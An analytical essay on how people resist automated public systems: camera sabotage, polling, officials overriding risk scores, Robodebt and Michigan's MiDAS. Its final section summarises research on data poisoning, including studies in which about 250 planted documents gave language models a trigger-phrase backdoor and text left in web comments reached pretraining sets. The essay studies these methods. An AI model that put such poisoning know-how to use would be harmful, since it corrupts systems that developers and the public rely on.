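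Ending a contract did not always turn the cameras off. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*, reported that some police departments had to unplug or remove the cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. Two Rivers, Wisconsin, decided to put bags over its cameras until the contract ran out. Brady O'Rourke had done much the same with a sign and a roof rake. The effect on the camera is the same, but the council acted for the whole town after a unanimous vote, while O'Rourke could speak only for himself.

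It is hard to say how much safety these towns gave up. Flock estimates that police used its cameras in more than a million investigations in 2025, according to *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center (Seets 2026). The company told Rankin that it had helped to solve about a million crimes. That is a much bigger claim, because police can use a camera in an investigation and still not solve the crime, or solve one that they would have solved without it. Anderson mentions a preliminary study suggesting that the cameras deter car theft.

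Errors are also easy to misinterpret, because a camera that rarely makes a false match can still send mostly false alerts. A Californian police department found in 2024 that Flock had misread the plate in 71 per cent of the alerts it sent. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them wanted by the police, and the camera spots all 100 but mistakes 250 others for wanted cars. It makes a false match for only one car in 4,000, yet 250 of its 350 alerts, or 71 per cent, are wrong. Such a camera could be valuable to a detective who checks each alert, but it could put innocent drivers in danger if officers stop them without checking.

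### How sponsors and wording move the polls

Depending on the poll, anything from about a fifth to almost two thirds of Americans object to plate readers.

| Poll or vote (2026 where dated) | What people were judging | Against | For | Against, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanwha Vision, a camera maker | Plate readers, with support "under strict rules" counted as support | At most 22% | 78% | At most 22% |
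| CivicScience | Plate readers such as Flock's | 36% | 43% | 46% |
| League City vote | Police continuing to use fixed cameras | 54% | 46% | 54% |
| YouGov | Cameras in their own community | 46% | 38% | 55% |
| National Policing Institute | Police use in their own community | 54% | 35% | 61% |
| Marquette, Wisconsin voters | Unacceptable violation of privacy, or important police tool | 63% | 37% | 63% |
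| Navigator Research | Police use of Flock cameras | 53% | 30% | 64% |

The differences come mostly from who asked, what they asked, and whom they reached. Sampling error explains little of them. It would be less than one percentage point in a random sample of 20,000 people, and about three points even in a sample of 1,000.

The lowest opposition appears in a survey by Hanwha Vision, a company that sells cameras. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* reports that 77.9 per cent of the 1,000 adults surveyed supported plate readers, but nearly half of those supporters insisted on strict rules. A sponsor can get a convenient result without falsifying anything, by choosing which answers to add together. LiveView Technologies, a Utah surveillance company, commissioned a Harris Poll and concluded that Americans endorse "targeted" technology and oppose "indiscriminate" surveillance, according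 to KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*. Hardly anyone would favour indiscriminate surveillance, so this result is little evidence of what people think about the cameras on any particular street.

Opponents also ask loaded questions. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), from a group that also advises on political messaging, reports that 55 per cent agreed that fighting crime should not require putting everyone under constant surveillance. Styf's *Poll* (2026) reports that the Marquette pollsters first told Wisconsin voters that Flock had 120,000 cameras that the company and police could use to track vehicles, and then asked for their view. The poll's published figures have no category for undecided voters. CivicScience, a market-research company, asked about support in general and found supporters narrowly ahead.

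*What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a National Policing Institute survey, tested the effect of wording directly and found that accurate but one-sided messages moved policy preferences by only 4.4 points in one direction and 3 in the other. The institute concludes that messaging barely matters. That is reasonable when one side has a large lead, but the two effects add up to 7.4 points, nearly as large as the 8-point gap between opponents and supporters in the YouGov survey.

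The purpose of the cameras mattered far more. In the institute's survey, 88 per cent accepted using them to find missing children and 18 per cent accepted using them to monitor protests. Polls that mention different uses can therefore produce very different results, even if the same camera serves both.

In the institute's survey, over 54 per cent of respondents opposed police use of plate readers in their community. But when asked what should happen to existing programmes, 44.8 per cent wanted to keep them with new restrictions and 15.6 per cent wanted to keep them as they were. Police1's *Survey* led with this combined 60 per cent. At least 15 per cent of respondents must have both opposed the cameras and wanted to keep them. Presumably they object to the way police use the cameras now and would accept them on stricter terms. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the institute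 surveyed an opt-in panel, whose members chose to join, rather than a random sample.

If that reading is right, much of the public objects to the terms on which cameras are used, not to the cameras themselves. Saboteurs cannot express that view well, because cutting down a camera ends its use in searches for stolen cars as well as for protesters.

Ontario's two polls differ for similar reasons. The CAA survey, which found 73 per cent support for the cameras, asked only drivers, and asked about places such as school zones, where support is easiest to win. The Angus Reid Institute asked all adults about a ban that a partisan premier, Doug Ford, had just imposed, so some people were probably judging him. Of its respondents with an opinion, 56 per cent thought the ban was wrong. The gap between the two figures does not mean that many people changed their minds. The safest conclusion is that supporters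 of the cameras outnumbered opponents both before and after the ban, by a margin that depends on the question.

### The four campaigns compared

| | France, 2018–19 | London, 2023–24 | Ontario, 2024–26 | United States, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 60–75% of the country's speed cameras | 987 recorded offences in seven months | One camera cut down seven times; 16 felled in one night | Vandalism in at least 36 states, among over 120,000 cameras |
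| Apparent motive | The 80 km/h limit, fuel tax, distrust of fines | The daily charge, fear of surveillance | Fines, seen as a "tax grab" | Surveillance and police misuse; for some, hostility to police |
| Public opinion | Majority against the limit in 2018, less so by 2020 | Mayor who extended the zone won by 11 points | 49% against the ban, 38% for it | 46% against the cameras, 38% for them, but 60% in another survey would keep existing programmes |
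| Effect on safety | Deaths up in one month, flat over the year; no firm conclusion | Not a road-safety measure; cleaner vehicles | Speeds up at 101 of 104 sites after the ban; too few deaths to judge | Possible deterrence of car theft; no firm conclusion |
| Outcome | Cameras repaired or replaced; 90 km/h restored on some roads | Zone and cameras stayed | Province banned the cameras | At least 214 terminations or suspensions by late August, while the company reported growth |

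Camera saboteurs shared the majority's view in France and the United States, but a minority's view in London and Ontario. The amount of damage was not a reliable guide to public opinion either. London's police recorded nearly a thousand offences, yet the city re-elected the mayor responsible for the cameras, while League City voted its cameras out after an ordinary political campaign. An official can therefore learn almost nothing from sabotage alone about what most residents think. A poll would be more useful, preferably one that covers the terms on which people would accept the cameras as well as whether they like them.

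We cannot tell from four well-known cases how often saboteurs agree with the majority. These cases are well known because the sabotage was dramatic, and a fair sample would also include the towns where people disliked their cameras but left them alone.

The outcomes do not follow majority opinion closely either. Ontario's saboteurs got everything they wanted because the premier agreed with them, although the public leaned against them. In the United States, many councils cancelled their cameras, but the public and candidates of both parties sided with the saboteurs, and a run of police scandals helped their cause. The cancellations are therefore poor evidence that sabotage works. Comparing cancellations in similar towns with and without vandalism would be more informative.

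Public agreement with saboteurs can change over time. In France, opposition to the new speed limit faded after people had lived with it for a while. When the first coordinated attacks on Flock cameras came in 2025, YouGov still found most Americans in favour of the cameras, and the majority turned against them only in 2026. The early saboteurs might then have claimed that they had seen the danger before everyone else. London's saboteurs could have made the same claim in 2023, but Londoners have so far not come round to their view.

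## Does noncompliance follow real faults? Evidence from welfare and the courts

Polls can show whether people who resist a system share the majority's view of it, but not whether the system makes mistakes. Researchers can test for mistakes more directly in welfare agencies and courts, because each decision concerns one person or family and they can often find out later whether it was right. If people resist faulty decisions more often than sound ones, officials can use resistance to find faults even where it is a poor guide to public opinion.

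Officials' overrides are the easiest form of resistance to test, because the agency usually records both what the system recommended and what the official did.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

Call screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that someone will report the child again and the risk that the county will remove the child from home. The tool displays the higher score. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

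The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores, mainly because database queries had wrongly returned zeros. The error gave researchers a rare chance to study how screeners respond to false scores, since deliberately showing them false scores for real children would be unethical. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores screeners saw.

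Screeners often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have been right, because more than half of the under-scored families they sent on received services after a visit, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The decision to provide services is also a social worker's judgement, but it is based on seeing the family.

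The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Screeners sent on 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. In a later and more careful analysis with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 mistaken flags. With so few cases, a figure of 57 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. They also found signs that screeners investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag. The flag may have influenced screeners even when it was wrong, perhaps because ignoring it meant going to a supervisor.

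The fault also tended to affect families with long histories more, because the zeros had more information to wipe out. Screeners could still read that history in the county's database, so a screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of these families. Screeners clearly did look at it, because after the tool arrived they investigated 77 per cent of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65 per cent. But the results show only that they combined the score with their own information, not that they knew the score was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which studied the same fault, found that experience did not seem to help.

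The screeners' judgement also narrowed a racial gap. If the county had investigated the same number of reports strictly in order of score, it would have investigated 66 per cent of those involving Black children and 51 per cent of the rest. It actually investigated 62 and 53 per cent.

### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

Bail judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations.

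These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A strict judge will also see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. The study deals with these problems in three steps.

1. The court's rota assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so judges working the same shifts see similar defendants.
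2. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the conduct of those defendants is a good guide to how the whole group would behave. By extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent, the researchers estimated the misconduct rate for everyone below each score.
3. They compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, the comparison is with the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest.

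At the same release rates, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, becoming more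 likely to detain other defendants who posed little risk.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the findings about the best judges as suggestive because the sample is small. Ten per cent of 62 is only about six people. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is better supported. It depends on the extrapolation in the second step, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extrapolated in other ways and when they analysed different types of misconduct and defendant separately.

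### Why both results can hold

The Allegheny studies test whether officials depart more often from a miscalculated score than from a correct one, while the bail study measures whether officials improve on an algorithm that is working as designed. Officials can be fairly good at noticing bad scores and still make decisions worse overall.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and a data fault has corrupted 50 of them. Officials override 40 per cent of the corrupted recommendations and 20 per cent of the others, which comes to 20 corrupted and 190 uncorrupted. They are twice as likely to reject a corrupted recommendation, yet more than nine in ten of their overrides reject uncorrupted ones. If most of those 190 overrides are mistakes, the agency would get better decisions by banning overrides, but it would lose a useful warning. If the fault spread to 500 recommendations, overrides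 would rise from 210 to 300 at the same override rates, giving an agency that counted them a reason to investigate.

The officials also had different information. Allegheny's screeners knew what the caller had said and could read the family's records. The bail judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report that listed everything the algorithm had used and little else. The hearing took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes, and seldom included questions to the defendant. A judge in that position has few good reasons to trust her own judgment over the score.

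A low override rate does not prove that a system is sound either, because some officials may go along with recommendations they privately doubt. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a defendant commits a crime after release, for instance, a judge who followed the algorithm can point to its recommendation.

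### What newer studies add

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more favourable to human judgement, at least in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not for others. Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it freed them to concentrate on things it left out, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse on its own, but they couldn't test this directly because the law did not allow it to decide alone.

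*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. This supports giving officials a score and letting them depart from it, but it does not show whether their departures were good decisions.

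The evidence on parole officers in Georgia is harder to interpret. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 cases near the cut-offs between levels of supervision. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm advised, fewer parolees were rearrested within three years, but choosing lighter supervision had no clear effect on rearrests. The first result may not show that officers were good at spotting risk, since closer supervision might have reduced offending by anyone who received it. The second is better evidence that the officers knew something useful, because they saved effort without a detectable rise in rearrests.

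Unlike these trials, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, recorded what officials say when a score surprises them. It used transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which social workers discussed 207 reports, and found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. The teams with access to the tool formed a view before looking at the score. Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, but when it differed, they explained why it must be wrong, usually by pointing out that it was based on a family's past and didn't take the latest report into account. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind the score.

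The teams' criticisms were often fair, since the tool did ignore the latest report. But the teams would presumably have accepted a score that suited them even if it was miscalculated, and explained away a correct score that didn't. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool, so the teams were not protesting when they disagreed with it.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. An agency therefore cannot assume that its staff will catch the worst errors just because they have the power to step in.

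### India's attendance photographs

People subject to a system usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, but they also have more to gain from a false statement. India's rural employment guarantee shows how hard it can be to tell honest workarounds from fraud. The scheme promised rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, and officials had long worried about supervisors who claimed wages for people who never came. In 2021 the government launched an app to prevent this. Informatics' *Appscape October 2025* (2025), an official publication, says that time- and location-stamped photographs minimise the scope for "proxy attendance". According to the Ministry of Rural Development, supervisors at almost all worksites had to take two such photographs of the workers each day from January 2023.

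On 8 July 2025 the ministry admitted that people were widely misusing the app. According to The Wire, the ministry's circular described photographs of other photographs, irrelevant images, attendance figures that did not match the pictures, and missing afternoon sessions. The ministry ordered states to set up teams of existing staff to check the uploads by hand every day. Down To Earth points out that officials would now be verifying the data that the app was supposed to automate.

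Each kind of irregularity could have an honest explanation or a dishonest one. The explanations below are possibilities, not findings.

| What the ministry found | A workaround for a failure | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a photograph | The app crashed, so the supervisor copied a picture taken on another phone | Someone reused an old picture to claim wages for absent workers |
| An irrelevant image | The camera failed, and any upload seemed better than none | No work took place |
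| No afternoon photograph | There was no signal, or the crew had finished its task | The workers had left early or never came |
| More names than faces | Some workers were out of the frame | The supervisor added names |

Suppose 20 people dig a pond, the app fails, and the supervisor uploads a copied photograph so that they all get the wages they are owed. At another site, 12 people dig and the supervisor uploads a copied photograph to claim wages for 20, so the government loses eight days' pay. An official checking the pictures may discover that both are copies without learning which supervisor was stealing. Somebody would have to measure the ponds or ask the villagers who had worked there.

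The opposite error leaves even less trace, because a labourer who worked all day but whose photograph never reached the server looks the same in the data as one who stayed at home. Imran Masood, a member of parliament, asked the government how many workers had been unable to record their attendance because of problems with the app, in a question printed in the Ministry of Rural Development's *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025). The app cannot supply that figure by itself, because it records only the attendance that supervisors managed to upload.

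Workers' groups had complained about the app long before the circular. According to The Wire, unions and field researchers warned soon after it became compulsory in 2022 that it was unreliable and shut people out. Counterview's *NREGA Sangharsh Morcha demands rollback of NMMS App, restoration of workers' rights* (2025) reports that the Morcha, a coalition of workers' groups, objected that supervisors had to own smartphones although most were rural women with little experience of digital technology. The coalition took the circular as an admission of deep-rooted corruption under a failed system. It may well be right about both the corruption and the system. A badly designed app gives honest supervisors a reason to upload false pictures, which makes the dishonest ones harder to spot.

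The irregular photographs are therefore good evidence that the app failed to prove attendance, but they show little about whether workers thought it unfair, and they can't show how many people lost wages. The groups' complaints were more informative because they described what was going wrong.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a fault that anyone could check with a few payslips. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payment depends on it. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no other evidence, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

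Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, reporting everything correctly. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income under averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
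| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit the law allowed | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due under averaging | None claimed | $100 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Her annual income is $26,000, or $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The scheme's calculation would put her entitlement while unemployed at only $100 a fortnight, and she would receive a demand for 13 × $450, or $5,850, although she owes nothing.

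Averaging could also understate what a cheat owed. Suppose a man secretly earns $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and nothing in the rest of the year. He owes $5,850, but averaging puts his income at $500 a fortnight and his debt at only $2,600. The method is reliable for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that officials had previously used averaging rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting information. It also found that Robodebt's use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. The government planned to apply the scheme to more than 850,000 possible overpayments and recover over $1 billion.

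Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members quickly saw the problem. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the use of averaging. The Department of Human Services neither appealed nor changed its method. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to the Canberra Times. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where they would have become public.

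The tribunal's first tier ruled against Robodebt debts 220 times in all, and the government appealed none of the rulings, Carney writes in an article for the University of Sydney (2023). First-tier hearings are private, and the government did not tell all the tribunal's members about the earlier rulings. Carney accuses the government of gaming the tribunal. He is not a neutral observer, since some of the ignored rulings were his own, but the Royal Commission also found that the lack of appeals had shielded the government from bad publicity. The scheme continued until 2019 despite the rulings and several inquiries by oversight agencies, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

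The delay affected many people. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission cites 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards, the period in which it says most people were targeted. The scheme applied the same faulty method to everyone, so a single well-reasoned ruling was enough to show that many other debts were suspect. An official who judged the scheme by the number of successful challenges might still have thought it nearly perfect, because the 220 adverse rulings amount to only about one for every 3,100 reviews.

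The people who paid gave no such warning, because a payment on a false debt looked the same in the government's accounts as a payment on a real one. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that some could not respond to the letters because of disability, distress or disadvantage. Others may no longer have had payslips from years before.

### Michigan's false accusations

In Michigan, formal appeals came close to revealing the true error rate. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, a computer system called MiDAS flagged 53,633 unemployment benefit cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that when the state reviewed some of those cases, it found the accusation was wrong 93 per cent of the time. Like the figure for Flock's false alerts, this is a share of accusations, not of all claims. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent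 Error Rate* says that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a fault in importing data, which often left the system without the information it needed to judge a case.

Appeals had pointed to almost the same figure. The state auditor found in February 2016 that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The appeals did not exaggerate the system's error rate, perhaps because so few of the accused were guilty. One would normally expect them to, because guilty people have less reason to appeal.

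The agency had plenty of warning. Its backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to an audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). Some of those appeals probably had nothing to do with fraud, but a backlog that large should have prompted someone to check the outcomes. Michigan Public (2015) reported that by August critics were saying publicly that the system had ruined innocent people, while state officials praised it for saving money. Many victims could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

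### When noncompliance is informative

Resistance is a better guide to faults when the person resisting knows the case. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the family's records, and Robodebt's victims knew when they had been out of work. The bail judges had only a short report. They had no obvious financial reason to override the algorithm, so their errors show that sincere resistance can be wrong when the person knows little about the case.

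Resistance is also better evidence of a fault when the person has **little to gain** from being believed if she is wrong. A supervisor who lists absent workers can pocket their wages, so a false photograph is weak evidence about the app. Benefit claimants stood to gain thousands of dollars by getting a debt cancelled, but their appeals were still informative because a tribunal independently checked the evidence. Without such a check, even a justified complaint is easy to dismiss. Students who contested the 2020 English exam grades, for example, knew their own work well, but nearly all of them would have liked a higher grade.

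Finally, there must be **a record of overrides and appeals**, read by someone who can act on it. A count is a start, but the reasons are often more useful. Allegheny's screeners could correct individual cases without the county learning that the tool was broken. If they had noted why they rejected each score, a supervisor might have noticed that the same family histories kept going missing. Good records are not enough if officials disregard them, as Australia's government did with a tribunal's written reasons.

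Even a well-kept record covers only the people who resist, so an agency that wants to know how often its system is wrong should also check a random sample of unchallenged decisions. In Michigan, the unchallenged decisions would have included those against people who did not learn in time that they could appeal.

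## What data poisoning and false data can achieve and communicate

Officials can learn from appeals and overrides only if the people who make them describe real cases. Other people resist by giving a system false data, or data chosen for its effect, to change its decisions or make its records useless. When a system learns from the public's data, a hundred people can sometimes change what it does, but it is much harder for them to let officials know why they did it.

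### How a small group can change what a system learns

Developers build a learning system by fitting it to past records. If most past claims from an address were fraudulent, the system will tend to flag the next claim from there. One person's record rarely matters among thousands, but people who alter their records in the same way can create a new pattern.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how many people this takes. In their model, the members of a collective add the same mark to their data, such as unusual formatting in a résumé, and give the data the label they want the system to associate with the mark, such as "software developer". A firm then trains its system on everyone's data. The collective's success, S, is the share of the whole population who would get the target label from the trained system if they added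 the mark.

In the form that Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, give it, the guarantee is

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε).

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of the population in the collective | 0.5% (500 people out of 100,000) |
| ξ | Share of ordinary data that has the mark anyway | 0.01% |
| Δ | The biggest lead that any other label has over the target label among ordinary data with the mark | 0.5 (50 percentage points) |
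| ε | How far the system falls short of learning the data perfectly | 0 |

With these values the guarantee is 1 − 199 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or about 99 per cent. Hardt and colleagues corrected the role of ε in 2024, but this makes no difference when ε is zero. Five hundred people can do so well because they only have to outnumber the people among the other 99,500 who happen to have the same mark, about ten in all.

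A common mark works much less well. If 1 per cent of ordinary résumés had it, the guaranteed success rate for the same 500 people would fall to 0.5 per cent. The collective would need about 4,800 members to guarantee 90 per cent success, compared with 50 for the rare mark. These guarantees are minimums, so a collective may do better in practice.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training more than 2,000 models on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. The models predicted which of ten computing skills each person had. When members changed both their text and their labels, they could control the prediction with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5 per cent of the training data. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target label, and they could get the skill onto the model's list but not reliably make it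 the top prediction. Longer training made the models easier to steer, so improving a system's accuracy may also make it more vulnerable.

Changing only the text is more realistic for government, because a claimant can choose how she fills in a form but the agency decides whether her claim was fraudulent. In this version of the model, only members whose data already has the target label add the mark. People who want an agency to trust a certain kind of claim would therefore need help from claimants the agency has already cleared.

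The guarantee then also depends on p, the lowest chance that any kind of record has the target label anyway. When ε is zero, the guarantee is 1 − ξ(1 − p)/(pα). For the 500 people with the rare mark, this is 98 per cent if p is 50 per cent and 82 per cent if p is 10 per cent, but there is no guarantee if p is 1 per cent. So the guarantee is weakest for people whom the agency almost always suspects, although they may have the most reason to use the method.

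All of this assumes that the operator trains on the altered data, and *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users may have no control over whether it does. An agency might train its model once on old records and never update it. Robodebt used a fixed calculation, so it had no training data to poison.

A collective also has to persuade people to join, and Hardt and colleagues use Olson's reasoning to work out when they will. Suppose full success is worth 1 to each person, joining carries a burden c on the same scale, and people who stay out get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the collective's level of success, S, is greater than c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once success passes 40 per cent. If outsiders get 90 per cent and c is unchanged, joining is never worthwhile. Anyone who hears about a mark can add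 it later, so a group that wants to limit free-riding has a reason to keep its mark secret.

### Mistakes, rivals and defences

Members may also get their instructions wrong. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong mark and a random label. In a collective of 0.5 per cent of the population, enough mistakes cut success from nearly 100 per cent to under 60 per cent. A collective half that size with a 10 per cent error rate did better than the larger one with a 40 per cent error rate. The training set had 20,000 résumés, so the smaller collective did better with about 45 correct entries than the larger one did with about 60, which suggests that the mistaken entries did damage. A small, disciplined group may therefore change a system more than a large, popular campaign.

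Opponents can use the same method. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) introduces a framework for studying rival campaigns on one system. Campaigns that attach different labels to the same mark can greatly reduce each other's chances of success. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) finds that success depends on the groups' size and how far they agree. Groups in full agreement count as one large group, while equal-sized groups in full conflict lose their guarantees of success.

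Suppose tenants try to teach a housing agency's system that a certain phrase is a sign of need, while an equally large group of landlords tries to teach it that the phrase is a sign of fraud. Neither group can count on succeeding. An official might notice that the system had become erratic about the phrase, but could not tell from its output that two organised groups disagreed about housing.

Operators can also defend against false data. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that first measures how distorted a set of ratings is overall, then looks for accounts that appear repeatedly where the ratings are distorted. In a test that assigned the same manipulated ratings to accounts with increasing reuse, the chance that the method ranked a manipulating account above an ordinary one rose from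 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to about 80 per cent. The method is therefore better at catching a few people who pose as a crowd than a real crowd whose members each act once.

Another defence is to choose whose data counts. On the social network X, volunteers rate notes that correct misleading posts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes a safeguard that recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If X asks a random 1 per cent of contributors, an attacker needs 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings counted. A random poll has the same advantage over an open consultation.

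Privacy protection can also hinder a collective. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collectives under differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person by limiting how far that person's data can change it. This also limits what a small group can do, so citizens may have to choose between keeping their data private and using it as leverage.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

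*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a large language model stays nearly the same as the training data grows. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, a hidden response called a backdoor.

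About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The bound for collectives helps explain why the percentage mattered so little. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the data, ξ is zero, and a perfect learner would learn the association from a group of any size. Real models need a certain number of examples to learn a pattern, which is probably why 100 documents failed.

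The result covers only simple backdoors, and Anthropic describes the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. A similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened when they kept training on clean text. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's filters.

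Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied those filters in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by simulating what would happen to text that outsiders left in the comment sections of web pages. They estimated that if someone tried this across a large crawl of the web, about 0.13 per cent of the pages would carry the text into a training set. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in one such set.

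They also tried to change the opinions a model expresses, which is closer to what a political campaign would want. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The raw models' answers came to favour that company. After ordinary training as an assistant, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the larger ones under 15 per cent. Opinions seem harder to plant in a finished assistant than the 250-document result might suggest, at least on subjects that many people write about.

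A government that buys a language model to answer questions or draft decisions takes on the risks of data poisoning. But a foreign state or a company can write 250 poisoned documents as easily as an aggrieved citizen can, so officials who found a backdoor would learn about the model's security but nothing about public opinion.

### Flooded tip lines

People can also disrupt a system that doesn't use machine learning, if officials depend on the public for its data. In March 2023 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an online tip line while investigating a clinic for transgender children in St Louis. PolitiFact noted that the form went well beyond that clinic, inviting any "complaint or concern about gender transition intervention". The following month, viral posts urged people to fill it with jokes. According to KCUR (2023), a public radio station in Kansas City, people sent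 false names, invented stories and the script of *Bee Movie*.

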